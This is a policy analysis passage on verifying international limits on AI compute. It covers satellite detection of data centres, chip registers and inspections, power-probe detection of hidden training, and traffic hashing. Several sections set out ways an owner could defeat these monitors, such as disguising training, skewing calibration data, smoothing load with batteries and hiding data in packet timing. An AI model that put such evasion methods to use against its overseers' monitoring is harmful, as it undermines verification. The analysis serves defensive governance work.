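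The September summit in Washington added the channel for reporting AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. If they agree on one, it may be the first number on AI that the two countries negotiate, but it would measure harm rather than computing power.

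In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons as possible topics. In the same article, a Chinese spokesman called for a central UN role in governing AI, which Trump's opposition to global regulation makes unlikely.

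The two governments argue about chips as a matter of trade and security. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November, and that China objected. Three days later the presidents met in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account, cooperation on AI would increase, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported.

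A Chinese scholar, Sun Chenghao, suggested in May that keeping chip exports out of the AI talks might improve the atmosphere. He may well be right, but a limit on compute would require the same negotiators to discuss both. The United States would also have to give China a full list of its chips while trying to stop China from getting the best ones.

Scher and colleagues expected progress to be gradual. They suggested that the two countries begin with joint declarations and secure channels, then confidentially tell each other the location and capacity of their data centres and give notice of large training runs. The countries would negotiate limits only after that. The incident channel and the statements about human control fit the beginning of this sequence. The topics that the two governments have announced do not include exchanging data-centre locations or verifying compute.

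## Finding data centres from outside

Until the United States and China tell each other where their data centres are, each has to find the other's by itself. Even if they exchanged lists, each would want to search for sites the other had left out. Searchers have a big advantage because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which a large data centre has to release outdoors, much as a radar has to transmit.

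Anyone can now do some of this work, because companies sell satellite pictures for between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute with a catalogue of large AI data centres, and from a study by the Federation of American Scientists. The two sources are not fully independent, because the person who wrote the study had worked on Epoch's catalogue.

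### What gives a large site away

Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, usually rectangular with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, mostly diesel, form a row along the walls. A nearby substation contains transformers that change the voltage of the incoming power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that the main hall usually has a large, flat, pale roof. If only lorries and loading bays surround such a building, it is probably a warehouse.

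Any one of these clues can mislead. A substation may serve the factory next door, and in China and the United Arab Emirates substations are often indoors. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans when seen from above, though one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

Free European satellite images, with pixels ten metres across, can show cleared land and new roofs. Analysts need pixels of about 50 cm to identify the equipment and 30 cm or less to count the fans.

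Satellite images are most useful during construction, when a site changes visibly from month to month. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of computers the owner plans to install. The Federation of American Scientists followed a 100 MW data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before confirmed it. On 21 April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also moved its target date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026.

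Permits can reveal more about a data centre than pictures do. In the United States, the owner normally needs an air-quality permit for the diesel generators. The application may list the generators and their power, and sometimes includes blueprints. In 2024, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Aerial photographs taken in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Outsiders could detect this breach because the permitted number was public and the turbines stood in the open.

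A thermal camera may show whether a data centre's chips are running, which an ordinary photograph does not. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW building that was reportedly due to start up in October 2025. The cooling units on the roof were uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet operating. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in the result. Drones also need access to the airspace, which a rival government would refuse. Satellites don't need that access, and in March 2026 a commercial operator, SatVu, launched one that records heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres. The Federation thinks this resolution would probably be fine enough for data centres but has not tested it.

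### From fans to chips

Treaty drafters care about computing power, but an analyst with a satellite picture starts with cooling fans. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It then calculates the power that the computers draw, called IT power:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

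The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. The next step gives the number of chips:

chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking)

Multiplying this by the chip's rated speed gives the site's FLOP/s. Dividing that by an H100's speed on 8-bit numbers, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, gives H100-equivalents.

The first possible error is misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for one building. The mistake was easy to notice because the building was far too small for that figure, but a smaller error might have gone into the catalogue.

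Even with the right type, the specifications allow the true cooling capacity to be twice or half the model's estimate. The model did better where Epoch had another figure to compare with, and its predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, this is a generous test because Epoch had adjusted the model partly to fit the same reference data. Epoch also estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

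Converting cooling capacity to IT power can add a large error. For one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Since Epoch assumes that total power at Google's sites peaks at 1.2 times IT power, the building should have at least 175 MW of IT power. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW for each building, and Epoch doesn't explain the gap in either source. Google may have installed spare towers. If so, an analyst could measure the cooling capacity perfectly and still overestimate IT power by a factor of two.

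The last uncertainty is the type of chip. Outsiders usually have to infer it from the building's owner and the chips that company was acquiring a few months earlier. By Epoch's estimates, two Omaha buildings have the same 79 MW of power, but the one that opened in April 2024 holds 40,000 H100-equivalents and the one that opened in June 2026 holds 111,000. Guessing the wrong generation of chip could therefore make an estimate of computing capacity wrong by a factor of nearly three.

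In 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a data centre has, what type they are and how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replied that broad estimates are still valuable. It noted that estimates for Colossus based on Epoch's method ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. A range that wide is good enough to identify one of the world's largest data centres, but it would not settle a dispute over a site close to a legal limit.

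### Stargate Abilene, step by step

OpenAI uses a data centre in Abilene, Texas, that has eight main buildings and is part of its Stargate project. Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite and drone images, permits and company statements to reconstruct how the data centre was built.

Workers began clearing land for the first two buildings around 31 May 2024. By 28 June 2025 Building 1 looked nearly finished, and its air-cooled chillers, each with 24 fans, were in place. OpenAI said that Oracle had begun delivering racks of Nvidia chips that month. On 26 September the cars outside Building 1 were neatly parked, while trucks and construction equipment still stood around Building 2. Epoch concluded that Building 1 was fully operational, 16 months after land clearing began. Crusoe, the developer, announced four days later that the first phase was live.

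Epoch puts the IT power of each building at 103 MW. The chips are mainly Nvidia B200s, which draw about 1,200 watts each in this kind of server. Epoch multiplies chip power by 1.74 to include the rest of the server and the network, which gives about 2,090 watts per chip, so 103 MW can run roughly 49,000 chips. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision, so each building has the computing power of around 125,000 H100s. Epoch's own figure is 127,000.

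In September 2026, Oracle said that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or 103 MW each. Crusoe had already reported 103 MW, so the match is a weak outside check and mainly shows that two companies involved in the project agree. Epoch's six estimates of the total power per building, including cooling, are a better guide to the uncertainty. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Some came from direct reports, which an analyst might not have for a foreign site.

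A building's exterior also doesn't reliably show when it starts operating. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on 24 March 2026. A month later, Oracle said only 200 MW was operational at the site, the equivalent of two buildings, so Epoch moved its estimate for the next two to late May. Epoch had no company date for the last two buildings and assumed they would take about as long as Building 3.

By November 2026 Epoch estimated that the Abilene site held just over a million H100-equivalents, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. That is about 200 times the cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s that Miotti and colleagues propose. The site would exceed the cap even if every estimate used to reach that figure were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction.

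### How much analysts have found

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch's catalogue covered sites with about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch has since added many more sites, and as of 3 December 2026 it estimated that the catalogue covered 46% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%.

Neither percentage measures how well satellites find data centres. Epoch mostly looked for the largest sites, began with the United States, and left out most sites that opened before 2024, so a more thorough search would find more. But Epoch learned about many sites from news reports and company announcements, which would not exist for a site a government was keeping secret.

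In Mississippi, for example, Epoch read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County. Analysts searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft data centres by accident while looking for one of Meta's in Ohio, but these were in a business park where the analysts already expected to find a data centre.

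Ownership is easier to estimate than location. Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to companies it can name. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of computing power at the end of 2025.

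Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder could be traced too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They use this as an upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but the bound is less reliable than it sounds, because Epoch did not follow individual chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership figures explains that Epoch divides Nvidia's sales among the biggest buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and each buyer's capital spending. The totals would be the same if a buyer quietly passed chips on. The figures for China also exclude smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and those are among the chips an American negotiator would most want to find.

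Government access to customer records would make data centres much easier to find. *Introducing Plan A*, an article about a proposed US-China deal, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the two governments together could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

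### The detection floor

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 MW, and that detection gets much harder below that size.

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program in 2025 to distinguish data centres from other buildings. It recognised every data centre in his sample above 10 MW but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites were in the sample or how many other buildings the program mistook for data centres.

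The test is weak evidence for a precise minimum size that the program can recognise. It included no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might have recognised a 5 MW site. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites can't be found, since a method that finds half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen.

The missing number of false positives matters just as much. In a search of a million buildings, 500 of them large data centres, a program that wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms, two for every real site. Analysts could check each one with sharper images, but if the program wrongly flagged one in fifty, they would have about 20,000 to check. These numbers are invented, but all searches for rare objects have this problem.

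Koopmanschap and Barten also make an engineering argument, which is probably stronger than the test. A 10 MW data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but usually has large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers outside. Such equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW and is normally found at much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. An array of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore suspicious. At 1 MW, a data centre can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kW, it needs only packaged air-conditioning units, which are found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

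Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. A utility can easily notice a 10 MW load that hardly varies between day and night, but the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines that can look similar, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A steady load of 100 kW is unremarkable among millions of commercial customers. Still, combining electricity records with photographs narrows the search, because a building that looks ordinary in a photograph may use far more power than its neighbours. The main obstacle is that a foreign government can take the photograph but needs the utility's cooperation, or a spy, to get the records.

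The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic about satellites. It thinks that even data centres of 50 to 100 MW or more may be too generic to find without some idea of where to look, and it regards automatic searching as still mostly an idea. Clymer's perfect score above 10 MW is compatible with this view, because recognising a data centre when shown the right building is a different task from searching a whole country for one. The Federation's view is based on an analyst's experience with two known sites and not on a test, so the question is open.

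All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if the owner is, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They stress that this range is very uncertain. They also acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single open study, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size.

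### The proposed limits compared with the floor

The table sets the proposed limits beside what an outsider might see, using Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure of 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Proposed rule at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Extensive plant | Aguirre's cap on a site |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Miotti and colleagues' cap on a site |
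| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | Aguirre's licensing threshold |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Miotti and colleagues' licensing threshold |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | Nothing distinctive | Scher and colleagues' monitoring threshold |

Satellites could do much of the monitoring for Aguirre's cap, but the cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is almost exactly at the detection floor. At 8-bit precision, that cap allows only about 5,000 H100s, which draw around 5 MW, in the range Clymer did not test. The limit of 16 H100s is so far below the floor that its drafters would rely on sales records and whistleblowers instead.

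A bigger difficulty is that the floor depends on heat, while the limits are on computing power, so a site just large enough to notice holds more computing power with each generation of chips. Epoch's estimates for the five buildings at Omaha, each with 79 MW of IT power, show how quickly that amount can grow. The last column scales the estimates down to a 10 MW site with the same chips.

| Building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents in 79 MW | H100-equivalents in 10 MW |
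|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 14,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 38,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 51,000 |

If the projection for 2028 is right, a site at the cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents would then need only about 2 MW for its computers. Clymer's program missed a data centre larger than that. Outsiders can just about check the cap today, but within two years a site at the cap would be too small for them to detect, even if the cap stayed the same. Lowering the cap to keep up with better algorithms would make sites at the cap even harder to detect.

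### Why the radars were easier

The United States and the Soviet Union each had about eight large phased-array radars in the 1980s. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023, with 70% confidence, that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. This was probably an undercount, because they lacked data on many Chinese sites and on sites that companies run for themselves. Owners have built many more since. Pilz and Heim also estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 MW.

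A radar's appearance also reveals more about its purpose than a data centre's does. American analysts identified the Krasnoyarsk radar as an early-warning radar from its size, shape and direction, before it was switched on. A data centre doesn't have to face a particular way and can stand almost anywhere with enough power. Analysts who find one may still not know whether it holds AI accelerators or ordinary servers. Even at known AI sites, Epoch sometimes can't tell which company is using the chips.

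Data centres are also quicker to build than early-warning radars. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time from the start of construction to operation at just over a year to about 3.6 years for data centres in Epoch's catalogue. The new radar at Thule took almost four years from contract to operation, and Krasnoyarsk was still unfinished six years after American intelligence first noticed it.

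Pictures of a construction site may give useful warning only late in the build. Freshly cleared land could be for a warehouse, and analysts can be fairly confident that a site is a data centre only when they see the cooling equipment. At Abilene, the chillers were in place on Building 1 about three months before it was fully operational. Someone relying on pictures alone might have had only three months to object, less time than the United States and the Soviet Union needed to start discussing most of their disputes. Permits and company announcements gave far more notice.

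### What intelligence agencies may add

Epoch and the Federation rely mostly on sources that anyone can buy or look up. Governments can also use national technical means (NTM), spies and police powers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart suggest that agencies monitor power grids and off-grid generation and intercept the communications of AI developers, data centres and chip makers. They also recommend conducting interviews and encouraging whistleblowers. An engineer who describes a secret site could be more useful than years of photographs, because analysts would then know where to look.

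Sensors that pick up vibrations, noise or electromagnetic emissions might also help, especially with underground sites. Someone has to place them near the building, so they can confirm a suspicion but are little use for searching a country.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, recommends combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites. The companies that supply data centres could also provide leads, since a large site needs many specialised parts besides chips. Under an agreement with inspections, an analyst could point to a building in the images and ask someone to look inside, so the images would not have to be conclusive. A false alarm would then lead to a wasted visit, whereas without inspections it could start a dispute like the one over the Soviet launch-control posts, which took about four years to settle.

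The agencies do not disclose how small a site they can find. They may be able to find sites much smaller than 10 MW, but Koopmanschap and Barten say they cannot estimate the minimum because of this secrecy. The secrecy might make a government hesitate to hide a data centre, as Graybeal thought it had deterred Soviet cheating. But legislators and smaller countries would have to take the agencies' word that a limit on compute was verifiable.

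## Checking a known data centre for upgrades and changed use

When the US Air Force upgraded the Thule radar, it put new computers into a building that looked the same afterwards. The owner of a data centre can do this every few years and has an innocent reason to, because chips wear out and go out of date. A satellite image shows where the building stands and roughly how much heat it gives off, but neither changes if the owner swaps the chips and keeps power use constant.

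### New chips on the same power supply

Suppose an owner has declared a site that draws 100 MW and holds 100,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly 1 kW each. If the owner installs chips that do k times as much computation per watt, the site has k times the capacity on the same power supply. Epoch AI's estimates for the data centres at Abilene and Omaha give some realistic values of k.

| Chips in the building | H100-equivalents per MW | k | Capacity at 100 MW |
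|---|---|---|---|
| As declared | 1,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| As at Abilene | 1,230 | 1.2 | 123,000 |
| As at Omaha, June 2026 | 1,410 | 1.4 | 141,000 |
| As at Omaha, January 2028 (projected) | 3,850 | 3.8 | 385,000 |
| As at Omaha, July 2028 (projected) | 5,080 | 5.1 | 508,000 |

These values are approximate, because Epoch counts only the power the computers draw and the 1 kW figure is rounded. A swap to the chips of mid-2026 would add about 40% to capacity, which is within the error Epoch allows for in its estimates of IT power. By mid-2028, a swap might multiply capacity by five. Older sites would gain more. At Omaha, for example, the chips of 2026 would nearly triple the capacity of the oldest building.

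Counting chips can be misleading here. At Abilene's 2,090 watts per chip, a refitted 100 MW site would hold about 48,000 chips instead of 100,000. The owner could truthfully report halving the number of chips, although computing capacity had gone up by about a fifth.

The owner can also raise capacity by replacing only some of the chips. If new chips deliver k times as much computing per watt and take over a share f of the power, capacity grows by a factor of 1 + f(k − 1). With k = 5, refitting a quarter of the site doubles its capacity, and an inspector who saw only the other three quarters would find nothing wrong.

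### Changes of use

An owner can also break a rule without changing the equipment. For example, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets a site run models but not train large new ones, so an owner could break it by starting a different program on the same computers.

Owners also convert buildings previously used for other purposes into AI data centres. A cryptocurrency mine already has a large power supply, but the owner has to replace the mining chips because they can't train AI models. A factory has floor space and often a strong grid connection. In 2024 xAI built its Colossus data centre in a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis. The company says the first phase took 122 days, whereas the first building at Abilene took 16 months. Someone watching from above would have had much less warning at Memphis than at Abilene, because the walls and roof were already there. The main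 new signs were outside the building, including the gas turbines.

A treaty that listed only existing data centres would miss a building later converted into one until somebody noticed the change. For similar reasons, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

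### What a lead-time test would ask

At Krasnoyarsk, American officials asked how quickly the Soviet Union could restore a forbidden radar from the parts it kept. If a data centre has to stop large-scale training, how quickly the owner could resume it depends on which parts the owner gives up. The times below are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

| What the owner gives up | What restoring it takes | Likely time |
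|---|---|---|
| Training software | Starting a program | Hours |
| Fast links between groups of chips | Reconnecting cables and switches | Days to weeks |
| Chips, if others are for sale | Delivery and installation | Months |
| Chips, if inspectors track all production | Smuggling, or a secret factory | Probably years |
| Power supply and cooling | Rebuilding much of the site | A year or more |

In an ordinary market, the power supply probably takes longest to replace. But the owner also needs power and cooling to serve users, so will want to keep them. Software and network links matter most for large training runs, but the owner can restore them quickly.

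Chips could be the exception because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors watched those factories, an owner that had destroyed its chips could not easily replace them. Chips would then be the scarce component, as cruise missiles are for the B-52 force, and removing them would delay rebuilding the longest.

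Scher and Thiergart favour a milder conversion that slows the links between groups of chips. During training, these groups have to exchange gradients, the corrections to a model's parameters. Chips that serve users mostly send out text, which is far less data. An owner could keep fast links within each group of, say, 128 chips and strictly limit how much data enters or leaves the group.

Invented but plausible numbers illustrate the size of the gap. If 128 chips produce 100,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes per token, they need to send 0.4 MB a second. A model with 100 billion parameters has about 200 GB of gradients, at 2 bytes per parameter. Sending one full set over a link limited to 0.4 MB a second would take 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days, and a training run needs many such exchanges.

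The limit is easy to set too loosely. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, note that a chatbot service typically wraps every token in about 200 bytes of formatting. A link fast enough to carry this formatting could also carry the same gradients in under three hours, so the owner should have to add the formatting outside the slow link.

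The limit also has to withstand better methods of distributed training, in which several sites train one model. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state might link sites of about 5,000 chips each for one large covert training run. They think the limits need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code, but someone would still have to check that no cables had been added.

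### Registers, inspections and seals

Inspectors need a baseline to notice when a chip has been replaced. The owner first reports the model, serial number and position of every chip. Inspectors then visit, count the chips and install cameras, and the owner reports every later delivery and removal. If inspectors also track new chips from the factory, a chip without a matching delivery record is suspicious wherever they find it.

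They don't have to read 100,000 serial numbers at each visit. If the owner has secretly swapped a share p of the chips, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the owner has swapped 1% of the chips, inspectors who check a sample of 300 will detect the swap about 95% of the time. The method works only if they choose the chips themselves, at short notice, and can reach every hall.

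An inspection shows what hardware was in the racks that day, but not what the chips were computing. It also reveals the site's size, layout and suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, treats this information as much less sensitive than the models and code inside.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of methods for checking AI hardware, rates physical inspection as currently deployable, but adds that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Cameras and server-cabinet seals help between visits.

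Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. This reveals less about the data centre than a visit would. But an owner who extracts the key can have another device answer from the right place, and Scher and Thiergart think that chips probably need better protection before anyone can rely on the method. Location reports alone also wouldn't expose an upgrade, because an unregistered chip added to the data centre would not send one.

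### Recognising training from the power supply

Between visits, inspectors could leave a sensor on the power cables. Scher and Thiergart had expected that it would be hard to tell what chips were doing from their power consumption if a state was trying to hide it. Tests in 2026 went better than they had expected, though mostly on a single chip.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran one of 17 open models, or did one of 25 other things, including sitting idle. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models they had left out when fitting it. Training stands out mainly because of the optimiser update, when the chip rewrites the model's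 parameters at the end of each step. The chip draws less current during the update because it is mostly waiting for its memory.

They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested the classifier on each disguise in turn, after fitting it to the other three, and it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise mixed ordinary inference with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. The classifier caught this 48 to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in current raised the figure to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%.

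An owner might think of a fifth disguise, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried an approach that needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded an H200 doing permitted work (reading prompts, generating text and idling) and flagged anything that looked different. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows of hidden training under each of the five disguises tested. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

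The reference recording is the weak point, because inspectors have to make it on the owner's chips and the owner could secretly train a model while they do. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that only 5% of the windows in a calibration set would exceed it. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 in that set brought training to 5% of the total, which raised the threshold so far that the check missed the best-hidden run entirely. The change caused no extra alarms on permitted work, so nothing looked wrong. Even a trial with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem, because the check still caught more than 99% of such training. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must witness the recording and later test the monitor with work that closely resembles what they are trying to catch.

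False alarms are also a problem at a large site. If 100,000 chips each had a probe with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could monitor a random sample of chips, or act only when many alarms coincide. An alarm means only that the work doesn't match the declaration, so a harmless job that wasn't declared would also trigger one. Kimpson used one small model on one chip, while a commercial site would have to declare and record many more kinds of work.

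The probe can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used such physical signals to recover a neural network's design and parameters, and other work that reconstructed users' text from a model's internal routing. Their own probe took about ten million readings a second. A company, or a defence ministry with its own data centre, could reasonably refuse to let a rival government attach one.

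A slower meter where power enters the building would probably reveal less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated one in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. When thousands of chips train one model together, they compute, pause to exchange gradients and compute again, about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. The rhythm drifts as individual chips slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues instead used an algorithm from sonar that follows a drifting signal. With at least two readings a second, it detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

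Extreme variation in the amount of work in each step was the only one of eight disguises that defeated the algorithm. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the algorithm still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same result. These are good results for such a cheap instrument, but the power data came from a computer model, and any other load with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm. The main tests also assumed that the equipment between the chips and the meter passes the fluctuations on unchanged. Batteries that smooth the load might hide the signal, and an owner could justify installing them because they also help the electricity grid.

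### How much work a power meter can miss

Inspectors might also use power readings to limit the total amount of computation. Every operation uses energy, so they could work out how much the declared work should need and compare that with the meter. But the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured it on Nvidia A100 chips. An operation on 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, mostly depending on which numbers the chip was multiplying. Multiplying zeros used less energy.

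An owner can exploit this by doing the declared work on cheap numbers. The inspector can't tell and has to allow for expensive ones, which leaves energy to spare for hidden work. The hidden work can use 8-bit numbers, at about 0.51 picojoules per operation. If the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, the meter can't rule out hidden work of up to

hidden share = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

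where the 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power the chip draws when idle. The hidden work also has to fit into the time left over. At the worst value, h = 0.42, the hidden share is 1.16. The meter then can't exclude more hidden work than the chip could do if it spent all its time on 16-bit operations. (It fits because 8-bit operations run twice as fast.)

This is a worst case, and a real cheat might not manage every part of it at once. In an actual attack, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity without exceeding the energy allowance. The bound falls to 0.34 if inspectors can re-run the declared work, measure the energy it uses, and know the chip's clock speed, but stays at about 1 if they don't know the clock speed. With further assumptions about the kind of hidden work and how the chip idles, the bound falls to 0.059.

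Even six per cent is a lot of computing at a site with 100,000 H100s. The table applies these shares to the site's rated 16-bit speed of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. It assumes that the A100 results also hold for H100s and that all the hidden work goes into one training run.

| Hidden share | Basis | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | Power meter and checked number format | 2.4 hours | 101 days |
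| 0.41 | Actual attack | 6.9 hours | 285 days |
| 0.34 | Declared work re-run, clock speed known | 8.3 hours | 344 days |
| 0.059 | All further assumptions | 2 days | 5.4 years |

Energy accounting is therefore nearly useless for enforcing the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. To enforce a limit that strict, inspectors would have to identify what the computers are running. Energy accounting could help enforce a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold chosen by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues, if inspectors could also re-run the declared work.

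### Recording the traffic

A secretly trained model is of limited use if it can't be moved out of the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have designed a device that would sit on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world.

1. The device computes a hash of everything that passes, which is a short fingerprint of the data. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the data.
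2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, with the time of each. The owner stores the traffic.
3. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The owner has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work and checks that the declared model really produced those outputs.

If the owner has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 such checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, whatever the size of the data centre.

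The device also has to stop messages hidden in packet timing or in rarely used header fields, so it re-times the packets and overwrites those fields. The inspectors and the owner would not have to trust the same processor. Optical splitters copy the light in the fibre that carries the hashes, so the owner can confirm that only hashes go to the inspectors.

The device would also help against work spread over several sites, because the gradients would have to cross the monitored cables. It would not directly stop hidden work inside one building or somebody walking out with a disk, so inspectors would need guards and cameras for those. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

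### Re-running declared work

The secure facility in that plan has to compare its results with the owner's, but two computers often give slightly different answers to the same calculation. A chip rounds after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If inspectors accept approximate matches, an owner can hide messages in the small differences or blame rounding for discrepancies that have another cause.

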